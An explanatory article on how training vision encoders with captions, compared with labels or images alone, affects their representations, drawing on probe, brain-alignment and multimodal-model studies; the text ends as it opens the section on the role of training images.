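# How training on captions changes what vision encoders represent

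## How vision encoders are trained and how their representations are tested

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into one or more vectors (lists of numbers) that other systems use in place of the pixels. Image search, robots and language models that accept pictures rely on these encoders. Developers can train one on images with category labels, on images alone, or on images paired with captions. Captions have become the usual choice for language models. The three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 share one frozen encoder, SigLIP, according to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026). Qwen3-VL and Molmo 2 use its successor, SigLIP 2. Both encoders learned from captions. Researchers disagree about how captions change the resulting vectors.

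Most current encoders are vision transformers, which *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes step by step. The network cuts the image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one extra vector to collect information from the whole image. A stack of layers then updates every vector with information from the others. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, yields 14 × 14 = 196 patch vectors and one summary vector, called the image vector or embedding.

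An encoder is usually said to represent a property, such as whether an image contains a dog, if a simple classifier can recover that property from the encoder's vectors. It isn't enough for the vectors to contain the information, because the pixels contain it too, and a layer of a network can lose information about the image but never add any. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, 2016) makes the point that a good network makes the information easier for a simple classifier to use from layer to layer. A stricter definition requires the property to account for much of the variation in the vectors from image to image. Another requires some later system to act on the property. A property can meet the first definition and fail the other two, so the choice of test matters.

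### Labels, images alone, captions

A label-trained encoder learns from images people have sorted into a fixed list of categories. The standard dataset is ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and 1.28 million training images. A final linear layer turns the image vector into one score per category, and training adjusts the whole network to raise the correct category's score relative to the others. Training doesn't require the encoder to separate images with the same label, so a spaniel on a beach and a spaniel on a sofa can end up with the same vector. Caron and colleagues object that this reduces a rich image to one concept from a preset list.

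An image-only encoder learns without a list of categories. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, in which a program makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each copy into a vector, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps that vector to a second one. Training pulls the second vectors of the same image's two copies together and pushes them away from those of all other images in the batch. After training, the developers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

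Caption-trained encoders use text that already accompanies pictures on the web as supervision. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. It is a dual encoder, with one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. CLIP compares these vectors using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when two vectors point the same way.

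Before trying matching, Radford and colleagues trained a network to produce an image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a network that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Replacing this word prediction with matching made learning another four times faster. The network then only had to identify which caption in the batch belonged to the image, rather than predict how it was phrased.

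### The contrastive loss, worked for three pairs

A contrastive loss is a training objective that pulls matching pairs of vectors together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Take a batch of N image-caption pairs, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption, and the loss falls to zero as that probability approaches one. CLIP averages this over all images, does the same in the other direction (each caption picks its image), and takes the mean of the two averages.

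Suppose a batch holds three photographs with the following invented similarities.

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a dog on a sofa" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach photograph | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sofa photograph | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Soup photograph | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If τ is 0.1, dividing the top row by τ gives 5, 4 and 1. The exponentials of these are 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to 205.7. The right caption gets a probability of 148.4 / 205.7 = 0.72, so the loss for the beach photograph is −log 0.72 = 0.33. The losses for the sofa and soup photographs are 0.14 and 0.01, and the average of the three is 0.16. The same calculation on the columns gives losses of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.01, which also average about 0.16, so the loss for the batch is 0.16. If all captions were equally similar to all images, the loss would be log 3, or 1.10.

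Nearly all the remaining loss comes from confusing the two dogs. In the top row, the wrong sofa caption has a probability of 0.27 and the soup caption 0.01. The push away from each wrong caption is proportional to its probability, so training pushes the beach photograph away from the sofa caption about twenty times harder than from the soup caption. Both dog captions contain the concept "dog", so the encoder needs something else, such as sand or sea, to tell them apart. If the batch had held only one dog, "dog" would have been enough, and the loss would have done little to make the encoder register the beach. CLIP's actual batches hold 32,768 pairs, so wrong captions that nearly fit are more common, but the encoder still has to register whatever separates the right caption from the others in the batch.

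(The loss also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call this assumption noisy and imperfect, and it is easy to see why: a second photograph of a dog on a beach would count as a mismatch for the first one's caption.)

### What counts as the partner

SimCLR uses the same formula, with the vector of a second altered copy of the image in place of the caption's vector. The rest is the same except for the number of wrong partners. SimCLR compares each copy with both copies of every other image, 2(N − 1) in all, whereas CLIP compares an image with N − 1 wrong captions. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) built a controlled comparison on this overlap in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* They write the partner as T(x), where T distorts the image x in SimCLR and replaces it with a caption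 in CLIP. They note that the choice of T "encodes the equivalences" that the model should satisfy.

The partner an image is matched with thus determines which differences the encoder may ignore. SimCLR trains the encoder to match two copies of a photograph with different tints, so the exact tint is of no use. But any other photograph counts as a mismatch, even one of another dog on another beach, so the encoder has to keep something that tells them apart. Under CLIP, by contrast, the encoder doesn't need to separate two photographs with the same caption, however different their light, pose or camera angle, but it has to keep colour if captions mention it ("a red car").

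SimCLR trains a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph. When Chen and colleagues used only one kind of alteration, the network matched the copies almost perfectly but still learned poor representations. They suspect that with cropping alone, the network can rely on colour, because two crops of one photograph tend to have a similar spread of colours. Distorting the colours as well removes that shortcut.

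An encoder that is free to ignore an alteration does not necessarily ignore it. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added random rotations to the alterations, then trained small networks to tell how far an image had been turned. Using the vectors after the projection head, where the loss applies, the networks were right 25.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Using the vectors just before the head, they were right 67.6% of the time. The loss had therefore removed almost all information about rotation after the head, but only some of it before. CLIP has a single linear map at this point, so two researchers can both study "CLIP" but read different vectors, one before the map and the other after it.

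SigLIP's loss removes the competition within a row and classifies each of the N × N pairings separately as a match or a mismatch. DINO, the image-only method of Caron and colleagues, needs no mismatched pairs because it trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output on another view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

### Linear probes

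The most common test of an encoder is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, run labelled images through it, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the resulting vectors. If the classifier does well on new images, the vectors encode the labelled property in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates whether information is present in a representation, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a probe would have to be to extract it. A failed linear probe answers only the second question, so the information may still be present. A more powerful probe, given enough capacity, can learn the task itself. Researchers therefore also train the probe on control tasks, for instance with arbitrary labels, to see how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than the encoder's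 representation.

A probe's success also needs careful interpretation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from a network with random weights, if the network is wide enough. They then tested how much this matters in practice, using computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals in known positions. A probe on DINOv3, a recent image-only encoder, explained 88% of the variance in those positions. A probe on an untrained copy of the same network explained 33%, or 66% after they tuned the probe's settings. Training therefore improved the result, most clearly for the small animals, but much of the score did not depend on it.

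They also did the reverse, predicting the vectors from the positions. The positions accounted for 18% of the variation in DINOv3's summary vector, against 2% in the untrained copy. Training therefore made the vector depend much more on position, but most of the variation still came from something else. On photographs of faces annotated with forty attributes, the attributes accounted for 28% of the largest share of the variation they could have explained, in both CLIP and DINOv3.

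Neither measurement shows that anything uses the information. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports cases where language models that accept images answered incorrectly even though probes could recover the correct answer from their intermediate layers. The number of objects in each test picture differed from the familiar number, and the models often answered with the familiar one. Small nonlinear probes gave the correct count a probability above one half in 49.8% of these failures for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and in 62.5% for one with 7 billion.

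### Comparison with text and between images

Zero-shot classification needs no training on the task. The researcher writes a sentence for each category ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), runs the sentences through the text encoder, and assigns the image to the category whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. Changing the categories only requires writing new sentences. This test does not work for image-only encoders because they have no matching text encoder.

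A zero-shot classification score depends on the image encoder, the text encoder, and the wording of the text. "Crane," for example, can mean a bird or a machine. *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, a set of course slides by Xia and Liu (2026), reports that better phrasing and averaging over several phrasings raised CLIP's score by almost 5 points across 36 datasets, with the same images and image encoder. When zero-shot classification fails, the problem may be in the image vector, the text vector, or the comparison that reduces both to one number.

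Researchers can also compare an encoder's vectors for different images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, searched ten million images for pairs that one encoder scored above 0.8 in cosine similarity and another below 0.5, and examined what such pairs had in common. This method shows which differences between images most affect each encoder's vectors, and it needs no labels or text. It can't show that an encoder fails to represent a difference, because vectors with a high cosine similarity can still be easy to separate. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a linear probe would reliably tell them apart by the sign of the second number.

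### Attaching an encoder to a language model

A multimodal language model is a language model that also receives the output of a vision encoder. A connector, usually a small network, maps each patch vector from the encoder into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the mapped vectors along with the words of the question. To compare encoders, researchers hold the language model and the training recipe fixed, swap the encoder, and count how many questions about images the model answers correctly.

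Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, used an especially strict form of this test, in which they froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector. They compared three encoders that had the same architecture, were trained on the same 92 million image-caption pairs, and differed only in their training objective. One used CLIP's loss and one used SigLIP's. The third, their own LeVLJEPA, learned to predict the caption's vector from the image's vector and vice versa, without any wrong captions.

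| Test (accuracy in %) | What it reads | CLIP's loss | SigLIP's loss | LeVLJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, ImageNet | image vector and text vectors | 47.3 | 50.8 | 42.5 |
| Linear probe, ImageNet | image vector | 65.8 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Questions about photographs (VQAv2), Qwen-1.5B | 196 patch vectors | 49.4 | 47.7 | 54.1 |

Which encoder is better depends on the test. The encoder that did best when tested by comparison with text did worst at answering questions, and vice versa. Part of the reason is that a contrastive loss acts directly on the image vector and shapes the patch vectors only indirectly, while the language model that answers the questions receives only the patch vectors.

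Question answering comes closest to how people now use encoders, but it is an imprecise test of the encoder itself. In the same experiment an encoder with random weights reached 43.6%, so a large part of every score in the last row doesn't come from visual training. Even the random encoder passes on some visual information, given what Kutluozen and colleagues found about random networks. Scores can also hide an encoder's weaknesses because the language model can compensate for them. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) interfered with attention in three models built on CLIP and found that when the visual vectors carried less context, the language model could largely make up the loss.

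Encoder rankings can also shift with the language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) pairs encoders with two language models. SigLIP 2 encoders fill the top nine places, but two of them swap order when the language model changes. The same change raises one encoder's score from 84.7 to 91.8 on a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in the image.

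A language model attached to an encoder is in effect a very large probe. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) concludes that if the combination learns to write captions, the language model has learned that skill, because the encoder was never trained to produce text. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) offers a sensible way to find which part of the combination is responsible for errors. It trains probes at the encoder, after the connector and at the language model's output, and compares all three with the model's actual answer.

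### Why published encoders are hard to compare

Differences between the released CLIP and DINO models on these tests can't be put down to captions alone, because the models differ in almost everything else as well. According to Liu and colleagues, CLIP went through 400 million images 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion views, which took 73,000 hours on V100 processors. DINO went through 1.28 million images 300 times, or 384 million views, in about 1,000 hours. SigLIP had 40 billion views. CLIP's images also come from all over the web, while DINO's come from ImageNet.

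CLIP's training images were altered only by random cropping, while SimCLR's were also flipped, changed in colour and blurred. When Santurkar and colleagues trained both methods with CLIP's lighter alterations, average accuracy on new tasks fell by 10% for CLIP and 50% for SimCLR. A poor choice of alterations could therefore create a large apparent effect of captions where there is none.

Newer encoders combine several kinds of training. Xia and Liu describe SigLIP 2 as combining caption matching with a decoder, used during training, that writes captions and locates objects. For the last fifth of training, it adds DINO-style self-distillation and prediction of hidden patches. SigLIP 2 can fairly be called caption-trained, but any advantage it has over CLIP could come from any of these methods.

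Given this confound, there are three main views of what captions do. The first is that captions make the representation more about meaning, because a caption names what a picture shows and leaves out most of how it looks. The second is that the training images matter most, and that an encoder trained on the same images without the text would show many of the strengths credited to captions, including CLIP's robustness to unfamiliar kinds of image. The third is that matching images to captions trains an encoder to represent what is in a scene but not its structure, because "dog, beach" is usually enough to pick the right caption out of a batch.

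## The view that captions make the representation more about meaning

According to the first view, training an encoder to match images to captions changes which differences between images it represents most strongly, and extra images without text would not have the same effect. "Meaning" here covers only the kinds of object in a picture, the content of any writing in it, and what people commonly know about such objects. The best evidence comes from the few studies that trained encoders on the same images with and without captions.

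### CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images

Liu and colleagues trained a CLIP encoder and a DINO encoder from scratch, using the same vision transformer and 20 passes over the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. They then trained linear probes on both encoders and, for comparison, on the released versions of CLIP and DINO.

| Linear probe accuracy (%) | CLIP, matched | DINO, matched | CLIP, released | DINO, released |
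|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten everyday categories) | 90.7 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 | 80.8 | 61.2 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 | 74.9 | 71.0 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 | 89.7 | 83.2 |

The matched encoders scored about the same on ImageNet and on a newly collected ImageNet test set, so captions brought no general advantage in recognising everyday categories. However, CLIP led by 20.6 points on car models and by 9.3 on bird species. The lead on cars is about as large as that between the released models (19.6 points), even though the released CLIP processed 33 times as many images during training as the released DINO. The amount of data is therefore unlikely to explain the lead on cars.

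Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help an encoder tell apart categories that look alike, but DINO was two points ahead on flower species, which also look alike. One possible explanation is that captions help only with distinctions people write down. Someone selling a car names the model, while someone photographing a garden may just write "flowers". Earlier experiments by Santurkar and colleagues suggest that this is not the whole explanation. One of their datasets, Conceptual Captions, replaces proper names with general terms, so that "Justin Timberlake" becomes "pop artist". A CLIP encoder trained on 2 million of its images still beat SimCLR by 42.6% to 27.5% on car models and by 88.8% to 79.4% on flowers. The flower result in the newer study may therefore reflect something about DINO rather than about flowers.

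Searching for image pairs on which the two encoders disagree shows more directly what each represents. In the published examples, the pairs that CLIP scored as similar and DINO as different share a type of object or some text, but differ in style and setting. The pairs that only DINO scored as similar share colours or a visual style but show different things. A few chosen examples can't establish a pattern, so Liu and colleagues added two measurements. For images of single letters or digits, the average cosine similarity between different characters was 0.877 for DINO and 0.713 for CLIP, so CLIP kept the characters further apart. For images of grids, dots and checks, the average was 0.478 for DINO and 0.497 for CLIP.

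They interpret the second measurement as the reverse of the first, with DINO better at separating visual patterns. A difference of 0.019 is too small to support this, particularly because an encoder's average similarity also depends on how widely its vectors spread in general. The result for letters is much clearer, but telling letters apart is a narrower skill than representing meaning.

### The same encoders inside a language model

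Reading also mattered most when Liu and colleagues attached the matched encoders to a language model. They used the training recipe of LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal language model, first with the language model Vicuna-7B and then with the newer Qwen2-7B. They tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions from twenty datasets.

| Questions (accuracy in %) | CLIP + Vicuna | DINO + Vicuna | CLIP + Qwen2 | DINO + Qwen2 |
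|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Reading text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 41.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna, the two encoders tied on everything except reading text in images, which made up two of the twenty datasets. The tie on documents and charts is a little odd, since they also contain plenty of text. Perhaps both encoders scored too low there for a difference to show.

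With Qwen2 as the language model, the gap on reading text shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.8, and a gap of 3.9 points opens on general questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2 makes better use of the high-level content in CLIP's vectors. That may be right, but two language models are too few to tell which pattern is typical. The safer conclusion is that how much captions help a multimodal model depends partly on the language model that receives the vectors.

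They also tried to get more out of the captions. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered the average with Vicuna from 41.4% to 40.8%. Replacing CLIP's text encoder, which is trained from scratch, with a frozen copy of Vicuna-7B lowered it to 40.5%. So using a text encoder already trained on language did not produce a better vision encoder. At this scale, CLIP seems to need only a fairly simple interpretation of captions to benefit from them.

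Ten million images is few by current standards, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and the differences could shrink or grow with more. (Web-SSL, a project that trained image-only encoders on billions of web images, is the obvious test.)

### When captions help and when they hurt

Santurkar and colleagues had compared CLIP with SimCLR three years earlier, on a smaller scale but with more control over the captions. They began with COCO, which has about 120,000 photographs of everyday scenes with five captions each. Paid annotators wrote the captions and were told to describe only the important parts of the image, avoid proper names and use at least eight words. Every encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on the same kinds of altered images.

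The researchers then averaged the accuracy of linear probes over twelve other datasets. The label-trained encoder reached 47.2%, SimCLR 56.0% and CLIP 57.5%. CLIP reached 61.3% when one of an image's five captions was picked at random each time the image was used in training. The label-trained encoder did best of the four on COCO's own categories, but what it learned was less useful on the other datasets.

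With one fixed caption per image, CLIP's advantage over SimCLR was only 1.5 points, and it did slightly worse than SimCLR on birds, pets and scenes. The version of CLIP that gets a randomly picked caption each time is arguably the fairer comparison, because SimCLR also gets a newly altered copy of the image each time. Part of the extra benefit seems to come just from varied wording. CLIP reached 58.9% when a language model, GPT-J, wrote five paraphrases of a single human caption for each image.

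COCO's captions are unusually good, so Santurkar and colleagues also tested ordinary ones, using filtered descriptions from web pages (Conceptual Captions) and whatever Flickr users wrote about their own photographs (YFCC).

| Training images | SimCLR, Conceptual Captions | CLIP, Conceptual Captions | SimCLR, YFCC | CLIP, YFCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 34.7 |
| 200,000 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 |
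| 500,000 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| 2 million | 54.5 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 63.9 |

SimCLR's average hardly changes with more images, and even falls a little, though the runs on 2 million images made half as many passes over the data. CLIP's average rises by 12 points on one dataset and 29 on the other, but it starts lower. With 100,000 Flickr images, adding captions lowers the encoder's average by more than 20 points.

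Many of the Flickr captions barely describe the picture. One reads "Pombas New York - USA 27 de Setembro 2013". "Pombas" is Portuguese for pigeons, and the rest is a place and a date that an encoder has little chance of inferring from the pixels. Santurkar and colleagues point out that when captions vary this much, CLIP needs a large collection for the same word to appear even twice. In a small collection, an encoder can presumably lower its loss only by memorising which caption goes with which image, which teaches it nothing it can use on other images.

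One test held the images fixed and changed only the captions. BLIP, a model that writes captions, produced a new one for each of the 100,000 Flickr images, and CLIP's average accuracy rose from 34.7% to 54.8%. With ten BLIP captions per image it reached 59.1%, above SimCLR's 55.5%. Since the images were the same, the captions caused the change. However, BLIP had itself learned from a much larger collection of captioned images, so its captions also brought in knowledge from outside the 100,000. One COCO image with its caption contributed about as much to accuracy as two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

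Santurkar and colleagues conclude that a caption can be worth more than any number of images, which holds for SimCLR as they trained it. But they also list published results for two stronger image-only methods, BYOL and MoCLR, which had trained for 1,000 passes over 100 million images. Each averages about 66% over eleven of the tasks, compared with 63% for CLIP after 100 passes over 2 million images. Captions therefore greatly reduced the training needed, but enough images did make up for not having them.

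### Captions made from labels

Captions differ from labels in at least two ways. They contain more information, and the encoder is trained to pick the right caption out of a batch rather than to assign categories. The study's most informative experiment separates these two differences.

COCO's annotators had also marked which of 80 kinds of object each photograph contains. The label-trained encoder learned from these marks by answering 80 yes-or-no questions about each image. Santurkar and colleagues turned the same marks into captions, such as "A photo of a person, a tennis racket, a sports ball, a car", and trained CLIP on them. In a further experiment without text, they trained SimCLR by pairing each image with an altered copy of another photograph that shared at least one kind of object with it.

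| Training on COCO | Average on other datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Labels, as 80 yes-or-no questions | 47.2 |
| SimCLR, no labels or text | 56.0 |
| CLIP, one human caption per image | 57.5 |
| SimCLR, partner image shares an object | 58.7 |
| CLIP, captions listing the labels | 59.2 |
| CLIP, five human captions per image | 61.3 |

The plain lists did better than a single human caption. This seems to be mainly because the lists are consistent, while people choose different words for the same object and mention different parts of a scene. Making the lists vary in the same way, by leaving out objects at random and switching between synonyms, lowered the average from 59.2% to 56.6%.

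Switching from yes-or-no questions to five human captions gained 14.1 points. Switching to list captions gained 12.0 and switching to shared-object partners gained 11.5, even though neither used any information from people beyond the object annotations. So on COCO, most of the gain over label training comes from the form of the objective, and little from the richness of language. This makes sense because an encoder can discard far more of an image when it is trained on 80 fixed questions than when it is trained to match the image to its partner in a batch.

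Several things keep this from being a clean result, though:

- The list captions included counts, such as "four bowls" and "seven cups". The yes-or-no questions did not, so the two encoders learned from slightly different information.
- Eighty categories and 120,000 images make for a weak form of label training. ImageNet's 1,000 categories would leave an encoder fewer differences to ignore, and the gap might be smaller.
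- The twelve test datasets ask for the kind of object, scene or texture in an image. If human captions taught the encoder about actions or spatial relations, these tests would hardly register it.
- Human captions did add something. When CLIP could draw on five captions per image, human ones gave 61.3% and list captions about 59%.

The result also doesn't apply to the comparison with image-only training. CLIP and SimCLR use the same form of loss, so that can't explain why CLIP was almost 11 points ahead on 2 million images from Conceptual Captions. The content of the captions is a better explanation than the smaller differences between the two methods, such as CLIP's simpler projection head, which are unlikely to produce a gap that grows with the number of captions.

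The lists also carry meaning, because people decided that "tennis racket" was a category worth marking and the colour of the court wasn't. The experiment suggests that an encoder gets most of the benefit from this human choice of categories, and much less from sentences. This fits the view that captions make the representation more about meaning, but sentences seem to contribute less than the term "language supervision" implies.

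Two more recent studies bring language into training without matching images to captions. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, kept ordinary label training and added a second loss. They used a frozen language model to turn a description of each category into a vector. The second loss pushed the similarities between images in a batch toward the similarities between the descriptions of their categories. All images in a category share one description, so the text provides information about how the categories relate to each other but not about individual images.

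With the same images and labels, this raised accuracy from 58.7% to 65.6% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and from 71.5% to 80.6% for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories. A vision transformer on those 100 categories gained only 1.4 points. Some of the improvement may have little to do with meaning. Two images of the same category have identical descriptions, so the second loss also pulls them together. Assigning each category an arbitrary vector would have the same effect.

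Puniani, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Language Guidance*, retested a method that Banani and colleagues proposed in 2023. The method uses captions only to pair each image with the one whose caption is most similar, and SimCLR then trains on those pairs. Using a smaller network than the 2023 study and 2.8 million Reddit images, the method averaged 63.8% over ten tasks, compared with 64.1% for ordinary SimCLR.

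Average accuracy did not improve, but results on individual datasets changed. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 38.5% on bird species and from 61.2% to 66.7% on dishes of food, while it fell from 94.2% to 89.8% on satellite images and from 77.5% to 72.9% on CIFAR-10. Reddit has communities devoted to birds and to food, whose members name what they photograph. The captions seem to have moved the representation toward the distinctions their writers cared about and away from others.

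### Comparisons with human judgements and brains

If captions make an encoder's vectors more about meaning, those vectors should also match people's judgements of which things are alike more closely. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language modulates vision*, compared three published ResNet-50 encoders: MoCo, which was trained on images alone with a contrastive loss, an encoder trained on labels, and CLIP. For every pair of objects in three sets of pictures, they calculated how much each encoder's vectors differed, then correlated these differences with people's similarity judgements. On average, the match with people was lowest for MoCo, higher for the label-trained encoder and highest for CLIP.

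They then did the same with brain scans of people looking at pictures, using the part of the visual cortex that responds to objects. In all four datasets, CLIP accounted for some of the activity pattern that the other two encoders did not. This extra contribution was stronger in the left half of the brain, where most people's language areas lie.

These encoders were trained on different data (MoCo and the label-trained encoder learned from ImageNet), so the ranking could reflect the images as easily as the captions. When Wang and colleagues (2023) compared a CLIP-style encoder with an image-only one trained on the same 15 million images, CLIP's advantage in accounting for brain activity shrank, and what remained was mainly in areas that respond to bodies and faces.

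The study tries to get around this with data from 33 stroke patients. The researchers measured how intact the nerve fibres were between each patient's left visual cortex and the left angular gyrus, an area involved in language. The more intact the fibres, the better CLIP accounted for activity in the visual cortex (a correlation of 0.41) and the worse MoCo did (−0.50). The corresponding fibres on the right showed no such relation.

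The encoders stay the same from patient to patient, so differences in their training data can't produce this correlation by themselves. The correlation is decent evidence that CLIP's vectors resemble something that the connection to language adds to human vision, but it doesn't show that captions caused the resemblance. If CLIP's vectors were more about meaning only because it was trained on more images and more varied ones, damage to the language connection would weaken the match with CLIP in the same way.

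The test was also small, with pictures of fourteen fruits and vegetables. The patients saw the pictures in grey, while the encoders received them in colour. Of the six language areas the researchers examined, only the angular gyrus gave a significant overall result.

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) includes a comparison with matched data. In one task, participants learned by trial and error which of two cartoon dinosaurs wanted which pictures. In the other, they chose between two pictures to earn points. The hidden rules in both tasks depended on how metallic, food-like or animal-like the pictured thing was. The researchers trained a linear model on each task, one trial at a time, using an encoder's vectors, and measured how well its predictions matched people's choices.

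Of 86 models, versions of CLIP took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. The researchers then compared encoders trained on the same 15 million images with different losses. At every network size, encoders trained with CLIP's loss matched people's choices better than those trained with SimCLR's, and encoders trained with both losses did best.

Captions did not do this by separating the classes of object more cleanly, since SimCLR's vectors separated them better than CLIP's and were also closer to the features behind the hidden rules. Demircan and colleagues expected the opposite and have no explanation. They also warn that a caption may carry more information than an altered copy of an image, which would give CLIP an unfair advantage. That is a fair concern when comparing training methods in general, but it isn't much of an objection to the first view, which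 is about the extra information that captions provide.

### Knowledge of objects without captions

Several studies of image-only encoders provide evidence against a stronger version of the first view, in which an encoder needs captions to represent what people know about objects.

Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, trained linear probes to predict 278 attributes of everyday objects, from "is green" to "tastes good" and "is dangerous". They averaged an encoder's vectors over several pictures of each object and tested the probes on objects they had not been trained on. Caption-trained encoders did best, by a small margin. Image-only encoders did about as well as models trained only on text, even on attributes concerning an object's use or general facts about it. The encoders had very different training data, so the small margin is weak evidence about the effect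 of captions. The success of the image-only encoders is more informative. Tasty things tend to look like other tasty things, so an encoder that groups objects by appearance picks up some of this knowledge without captions.

Colour allows a stricter test, because researchers can remove it from the picture. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, collected images of 708 kinds of object that have one typical colour, turned them grey and evened out their brightness. They then trained a linear probe to predict the typical colour from the encoder's vectors. They tested the probe on kinds of object that were not in its training set, so it couldn't just learn that bananas are yellow and had to use something that grey bananas have in common with grey lemons and daffodils.

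| Encoder | Training | Typical colour correct, grey images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images only | 43.8 |
| SigLIP | captions | 42.4 |
| CLIP | captions | 41.5 |
| MAE | images only (fills in hidden patches) | 40.3 |
| Always guessing the commonest colour | none | 14.0 |

A fifth encoder with a different architecture, Swin-V2, reached 40.2%. The margins of error are several points wide and overlap, so the ranking means little, and captions made no clear difference. Size did make a difference. Accuracy rose from 41.8% with the smallest DINOv2 encoder to 48.0% with the largest, a bigger gap than the spread between the five encoders. However, each of the five was trained on different data, and the CLIP encoder had the disadvantage of larger patches, so this comparison could have missed a modest effect of captions.

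Two tests suggest that the probe picks up knowledge of objects and not traces of the original colour. The first repeated the experiment on pictures with false colours, such as a blue strawberry, after they had been turned grey. A probe could recover the typical colour but not the false one. The second test added a probe trained to name the object. In the later layers of every encoder except MAE, the predicted colour was the typical colour of the predicted object about 55% to 65% of the time.

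Training an encoder further as part of a language model did not reliably strengthen this kind of knowledge. The multimodal models Molmo and mPLUG-Owl both continued training a CLIP encoder. Afterwards, linear probes on the encoder were worse at recovering the typical colour and much worse at recovering the kind of object. Probes on the vectors inside the language model regained much of the lost accuracy, so the information had probably changed form rather than disappeared. In PaliGemma, which started from SigLIP, the encoder's results barely changed.

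In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision encoders need captions to learn what written words mean. They printed about 1,500 words and names onto background photographs and measured how each one changed the image's vector, compared with a scrambled patch of the same size. For each word, they then found the other words that changed the vector in the most similar way. For a country's name, they checked whether its capital was among the ten words with the most similar effects.

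In the two largest DINOv3 encoders, which learned from images alone, it was there for 60% of countries, compared with 55% in CLIP-B, a small CLIP encoder, and 2% in an untrained network. DINOv3's training photographs contained writing, and related words presumably often appear in the same picture, for example on a map or a road sign. CLIP-B was still ahead on synonyms, with 20% against 6% and 10% for the two DINOv3 encoders.

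Both of these DINOv3 encoders are much larger than CLIP-B. The DINOv3 encoder the same size as CLIP-B found none of the capitals, even though it was trained to imitate the largest DINOv3 encoder. The largest encoder of the previous generation, DINOv2, also found none. The training images differ here too, but the pattern resembles the one in the transfer experiments with BYOL and MoCLR. Captions gave a small encoder an ability that image-only training also produced at a far larger scale.

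## The view that the training images do the work

According to the second view, most of what people credit to captions comes from CLIP's larger and more varied training images. Studies of CLIP's robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images support this view.

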